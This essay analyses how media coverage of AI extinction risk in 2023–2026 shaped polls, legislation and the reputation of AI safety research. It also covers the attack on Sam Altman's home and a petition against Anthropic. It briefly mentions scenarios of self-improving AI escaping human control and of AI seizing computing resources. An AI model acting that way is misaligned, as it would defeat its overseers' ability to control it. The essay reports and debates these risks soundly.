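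To address the disputes about September's coverage, researchers need experiments that vary more than whether people see a warning. They could attribute the same statement to a laboratory employee, a professor or a campaigner to test whether the messenger matters. They could also show Hubinger's 10% figure to one group with a sceptic's objection and to another without it. Asking all participants how much they trust the outlet would test Ioan Marc Jones's claim that repeated figures leave citizens unsure what to believe.

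Research on agenda-setting suggests that coverage may also affect people's priorities more than their beliefs. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a Swedish study in which the public came to see issues as more important over time when traditional news covered them more. If AI follows this pattern, the share of voters who name it as a top issue should rise after a month like September 2026, even if the share who expect extinction does not. The Argument's figure of 6%, from just before that summer, would be a useful baseline.

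### From coverage to legislators

Politicians can respond to the press directly or to voters who have read it. Bruinsma and colleagues cite research showing that American state legislators respond strongly to public opinion. In Sweden, voters followed their parties' views on computers and robots during the 1980s and 1990s. In Britain, the press and politicians influence each other. So a finding about how coverage affects the law in one country may not hold in another.

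Researchers sampled 74 Swedish opinion pieces about AI and found that academics wrote 31 and politicians 14. The researchers take this as support for the idea that academics were leading the debate while Sweden's politicians stayed fairly quiet. Their evidence covers who wrote the articles but not who read them, so it can't show that any article changed a politician's mind.

Some politicians in Washington were already pressing for AI regulation when September's polls appeared. On 15 September Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, headlined a forum that called for tougher rules on AI. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, demanded mandatory safeguards the same day. Politico published its poll a day later, so it can't have prompted the forum or Van Hollen's demand, though the politicians may have been responding to the same news as the public.

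Legislators could also infer from the polls that most voters want caution, but not that voters would reward anyone in particular for it. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But the voters in the Fox News poll disagreed about who should oversee AI, with 28% choosing the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. In AP-NORC's poll, few people thought either party handled the issue better.

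Trump went against majority opinion. He called the warnings a "hoax" and, after meeting technology executives at the White House, said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. The House of Representatives was in recess until after the November midterm elections.

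## What has the coverage done to the standing of AI safety research?

Open Philanthropy made existential risk from AI a priority in 2016. Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, wrote that there was little status or money in the subject at the time, according to *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023, reprinted from the Washington Post). Ten years later, within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation, the Democratic leaders in the House and Senate called for urgent action on AI. *The debate over AI has taken over Washington* (Hindustan Times) also describes a House bill that would require outside evaluators and let the Commerce Department suspend models posing an imminent "catastrophic" risk.

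### From the margins to Congress

Press coverage helped AI safety research gain standing, but it spread that standing more than it created it. Much of it came from people who were already eminent. The extinction statement of May 2023 carried weight because of who signed it, though Mobile World Live's *Tech leaders warn of AI extinction threat* reported that Meta's leaders did not. Hinton won his 2024 Nobel prize for work on neural networks, not on safety, but reporters could then introduce his warnings as those of a Nobel laureate. The British government also gave the subject standing by convening the Bletchley Park summit.

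People can also take the danger seriously without respecting the research. In 2025 Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, though both institutes kept testing models. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and a few months later its American equivalent became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### The word "doomer"

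"Doomer" was internet slang for people who expected society to collapse, for instance when oil ran out, before anyone applied it to AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt put it in a headline in April 2023, and the New Yorker did the same a year later. In April 2026, Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* used "AI doomer" to describe a suspect in an attempted murder.

The word "doomer" now covers people who have little in common. It can refer to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain of extinction, or to a researcher who tests models and puts the risk at 5%. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* calls Anthropic "the most doomery company in the industry", though Anthropic builds some of the most advanced AI in the world. A reader who sees the word in a headline can tell that the writer disapproves of someone, but not what that person believes.

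### Reporters investigate the movement

The press has published a good deal of hostile reporting, which critics overlook when they say it merely repeated the warnings. Two weeks before the pause letter, Huet (2023) investigated effective altruism and related communities, including allegations of abuse, for Bloomberg Businessweek in *Silicon Valley's OBSESSION with the AI APOCALYPSE*.

The Washington Post's story on student groups followed in July. Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on recruiting and training people to work on the danger, and AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses. Student leaders could receive up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for group expenses. Timnit Gebru told the newspaper that the conversation had been "hijacked". Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, replied that racist algorithms and rogue AI both came from systems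 that did not behave as their programmers intended. He said the foundation had chosen the problem others neglected.

The most damaging evidence came from the students' own plans. Gabriel Mukobi, who founded Stanford's group, had written that it would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" to protect its reputation. Paul Edwards, who helped teach a Stanford class on human extinction, complained that the movement vetted its ideas on online forums, so that "the academic world is being cut out". That is a serious criticism of researchers who want people to treat their claims as science. The story also dwelt on the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor, and on an old racist message by Nick Bostrom. Both hurt the movement's reputation but have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

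Even so, the story reported progress for the field. ChatGPT had persuaded Edwards that there should be room to think about AI safety, and Stanford's computer science department was about to offer a regular class on alignment. In a reply included in *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, an Open Philanthropy employee was grateful that the reporter had let the foundation respond to several points before publication.

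In October 2023, Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in Senate offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow, and a fourth had one who came straight from OpenAI.

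Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that such advisers would promote a licensing system that only the biggest companies could afford. Levine argued that rules for the most powerful models would instead burden rich companies and spare start-ups. Horizon said it didn't screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term risks. However, Bordelon found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophes, though it also said the programme valued ideological diversity.

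Bordelon proved that the fellows had access, but had less evidence of what they did with it. One of the senators' fellows worked mainly on biotechnology, and a fellow on the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on a law about computer chips. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". Bordelon's evidence did not support a charge that strong, since he had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. He went on to write a series about the movement, and a reader listed the series in *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles*. Criticism of the fellowship continued in 2025 or later with the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

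Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives three reasons: the organisation was working with many donors instead of mainly one couple, people confused it with better-known bodies, and "open" no longer suited a funder that had stopped publishing notes on nearly every conversation with experts. The account doesn't mention press criticism. Its author was the organisation's first director of communications, hired in 2024 to rethink how it presented itself, so she had little reason to advertise a reputational problem. But the stated reasons are enough to explain the change, and nobody has produced evidence of another.

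### The backlash and SB 1047

Critics say the movement overreached in 2023 and suffered for it in 2024. In their account, donors who feared extinction had bought influence in universities and Congress, frightening headlines made strict laws seem urgent, and politicians eventually noticed what those laws would cost. Weiss-Blatt's review of 2024 gives roughly this account. OpenAI's board had added to the trouble in November 2023 by dismissing Sam Altman, who was back within five days. Some directors had ties to effective altruism, and many commentators blamed the movement.

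The critics' main example is SB 1047, the California bill that Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, so opponents could easily present it as the work of doomers.

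California legislators passed SB 1047 comfortably, which suggests the field had not lost its credibility with them. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill without dismissing the danger. He objected that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law on the same subject.

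Industry opposition is much better documented. OpenAI, Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. According to the Hindustan Times, the laws that California and New York passed in 2025 would have carried higher penalties and more liability without opposition from groups such as Leading the Future. Coverage may still have mattered, since ridicule of "doomers" was a convenient argument for lobbyists, but nothing in the record separates the effect of coverage from that of lobbying. Public concern about extinction fell during 2024, but warnings had become less frequent by then, so the fall is poor evidence that the warnings backfired.

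AI money was on both sides of the 2026 congressional races. By June, super PACs, political groups that can spend without limit, had put $43.3 million from the AI industry into these races, according to WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). More than $15 million went into one New York primary, for and against Alex Bores, who had co-sponsored the state's AI safety law. An early advertisement against him warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", an argument about business rather than whether AI could kill people. Bores lost. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reported that Anthropic gave $40 million to the group whose affiliate supported him.

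Political spending by AI company employees could hurt the field's reputation more than press coverage does. Leicht, a policy writer sympathetic to AI safety, warned in his July 2026 essay *The Flood* that these employees would soon be very rich and that many would spend their fortunes on politics. He thought that if the money went through a few like-minded groups, it would raise suspicion and unite opponents.

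### The attack at Sam Altman's home

At about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Guards put out the fire, and nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's offices, where he had allegedly threatened to burn the building down. The FBI said he was carrying a document about AI's danger to humanity that listed the names and addresses of executives and investors (Duffy, 2026, *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*). His lawyer said he was in a mental health crisis and called the incident a "property crime, at best". He pleaded not guilty, and in July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*).

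The public explanation for the attack on Sam Altman's home changed within two days. Altman first linked it to a critical New Yorker profile of him, before anyone had reported who did it or why. He called the profile "incendiary" but later withdrew the word. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) records what happened next in a series of updates. Reporters found essays in which the suspect wrote about extinction by AI and praised warriors who kill for ideas. The Decoder then described him as probably a follower of PauseAI, and later added the group's denial. His essays make fear of extinction a likely motive, but no court has yet tested the evidence.

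According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and attended no events. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one. The Decoder quoted a message saying it was "time to actually act". Another group, Stop AI, said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. These accounts show that he spent time among campaigners, but not that they encouraged him.

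Some outlets made the threat look larger than it was. Two days after the fire, police arrested two people over a gunshot near the house. Thubron's *Sam Altman's San Francisco home targeted by Molotov cocktail and gunfire* counted this as a second attack on Altman. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said it had no connection to him.

Duffy mentioned the fire alongside shots fired at the home of an Indianapolis councilman, where someone left a note reading "no data centers". Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026), in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, described a man who allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic's staff over a supposed theft. These cases belong in a story about hostility to AI, but a local dispute over a data centre is not evidence of how extinction warnings affect people.

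Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* blamed the movement's ideas and again counted the gunshot as an attack. It argued that anyone who believes AI will kill everyone, and who judges acts by their results, has no good reason to stop at petitions. It called the movement's condemnations of the attack sincere but said they leave this problem unsolved. Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, wrote that such violence would be wrong even if it worked, and that it doesn't work, because "nothing hurts your cause more". So even someone who judges acts only by their results has a reason to reject it. Dossier's reasoning would also count against anyone who warns of mass death, including people who campaign against nuclear weapons.

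Safety organisations condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI also argued that peaceful groups make violence less likely, because frightened people would act alone without them. That is plausible, though PauseAI has an obvious interest in believing it. The group called the suspect "a lone individual", but by June police were investigating whether he had help, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026).

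Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist, told Duffy that social movements often produce a "radical flank" whose outbursts can make moderates look more credible. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, feared the opposite. At OpenAI, policy chief Chris Lehane said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment there, publicly objected to lumping critics together as "doomers", but softened his view of Lehane's remarks after reading the full quotations.

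### What AI researchers think

Much of what people say about the field's reputation is based on impressions. In 2023 Yann LeCun wrote that AI researchers' most common reaction to prophecies of doom was "face palming". AI Impacts' survey that autumn only partly supports him. Many respondents thought such fears rested on misunderstanding, but almost half saw a substantial risk themselves.

The same surveys contain the best available measure of support for AI safety research. The share of respondents who wanted society to give it a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT. It was 70% in 2023 and, according to Alexander (2026) in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, 72% of 1,580 researchers in 2024. Most of the increase therefore came before extinction was front-page news, and two years of warnings, ridicule and investigations of the movement hardly changed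 the figure.

The surveys can't show how coverage has affected the field's standing. Different people answered each time, and most of those invited did not reply. Respondents also judge whether safety should have more priority than it has now, so a steady 70% could hide growing support if the field was already getting more money. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write "AI 2027", uses the 2024 survey to argue that academics are as worried as company staff. The survey is good evidence that concern extends well beyond the companies, but it doesn't measure whether researchers respect the people who speak for the field on television.

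### How loudly to warn

People in the field have long disagreed about publicity. Mukobi advertised his group to Stanford's students, but planned not to approach unsympathetic professors. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, has complained that effective altruist funders avoid public campaigns for a pause because they don't want to lose influence inside AI companies. Campaigners like her think that quiet influence has already been tried for long enough, and that the companies are racing anyway.

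September 2026 strengthened their case. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported that Coxon's posts were followed by a surge in public attention that years of technical papers had never produced. The political gains are harder to judge. In the November midterms, a political action committee that backs candidates who support regulating AI and data centres won all six races it entered. But the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* cautions that voters gave their clearest verdict on data centres, and that it is hard to tell how much they cared about losing control of AI.

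Advocates of restraint worry about failed predictions. Survival wouldn't really refute a forecast like Evan Hubinger's, since a 10% chance of extinction within a decade means a 90% chance of survival. But newspapers turned it into a prediction about 2030. If the world hasn't ended by 2031, many readers will remember that AI scientists said it would, and researchers who never said so may lose credibility because of a reporter's mistake. Sceptics run the same risk. In 2023 Edwards predicted that for 20 or 30 years there would be too many "humans in the loop" for AI to seize the computers it needed.

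Researchers who study AI's present harms have a different complaint, that other people keep treating them as allies. Gebru and Emily Bender had already rejected the pause letter that cited them. The Washington Post then listed Gebru among the movement's critics alongside the investor Marc Andreessen. He thinks fear of AI will hold the technology back, while she wants remedies for the harm it does. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Congress might pay attention to AI only once, and he didn't want "speculative science fiction" to use up that chance.

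Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar complaint three years later in the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). She said that talk of existential risk was again drawing attention away from dangers such as military AI, which already helps kill people.

### An unlikely coalition against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's stock market debut, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". At least 80 prominent people had signed by then, according to *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (The National, 2026). *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than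 1,000 signatures within a week.

The signatories would have made a strange group in 2023. They include Nate Soares, Max Tegmark and the leaders of PauseAI, but also Guillaume Verdon. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) identifies him as a leading voice of accelerationism, the movement for faster AI development. Gary Marcus, who rejects the extinction scenario, also signed, as did Émile Torres, a philosopher who campaigns against the ideas behind much of the safety movement. Dario Amodei had signed the same centre's extinction statement three years earlier.

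They could all sign because the statement is about Anthropic's honesty and doesn't give a probability of extinction or call for a pause. Safety researchers could object that Anthropic had weakened its pledges, and accelerationists that it had "lobbied for self-serving regulation". Anthropic did weaken a pledge in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. Its share prospectus also presented Claude's help in building the next Claude as a possible competitive advantage.

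The lobbying charge is more disputed. The centre alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York. Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for years. Both could be true, since a company can want regulation but prefer a mild version. In *AI #191*, Mowshowitz discussed a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to Congress and judged it weaker than a similar proposal already there.

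The Dossier called the statement a quarrel between two factions of doomers, one that trusts Anthropic to win the race and one that wants to end the race. Safety advocates do disagree about this, and some think the most responsible company should stay ahead. But the Dossier named only safety campaigners among the signatories and left out Verdon, who is not a doomer.
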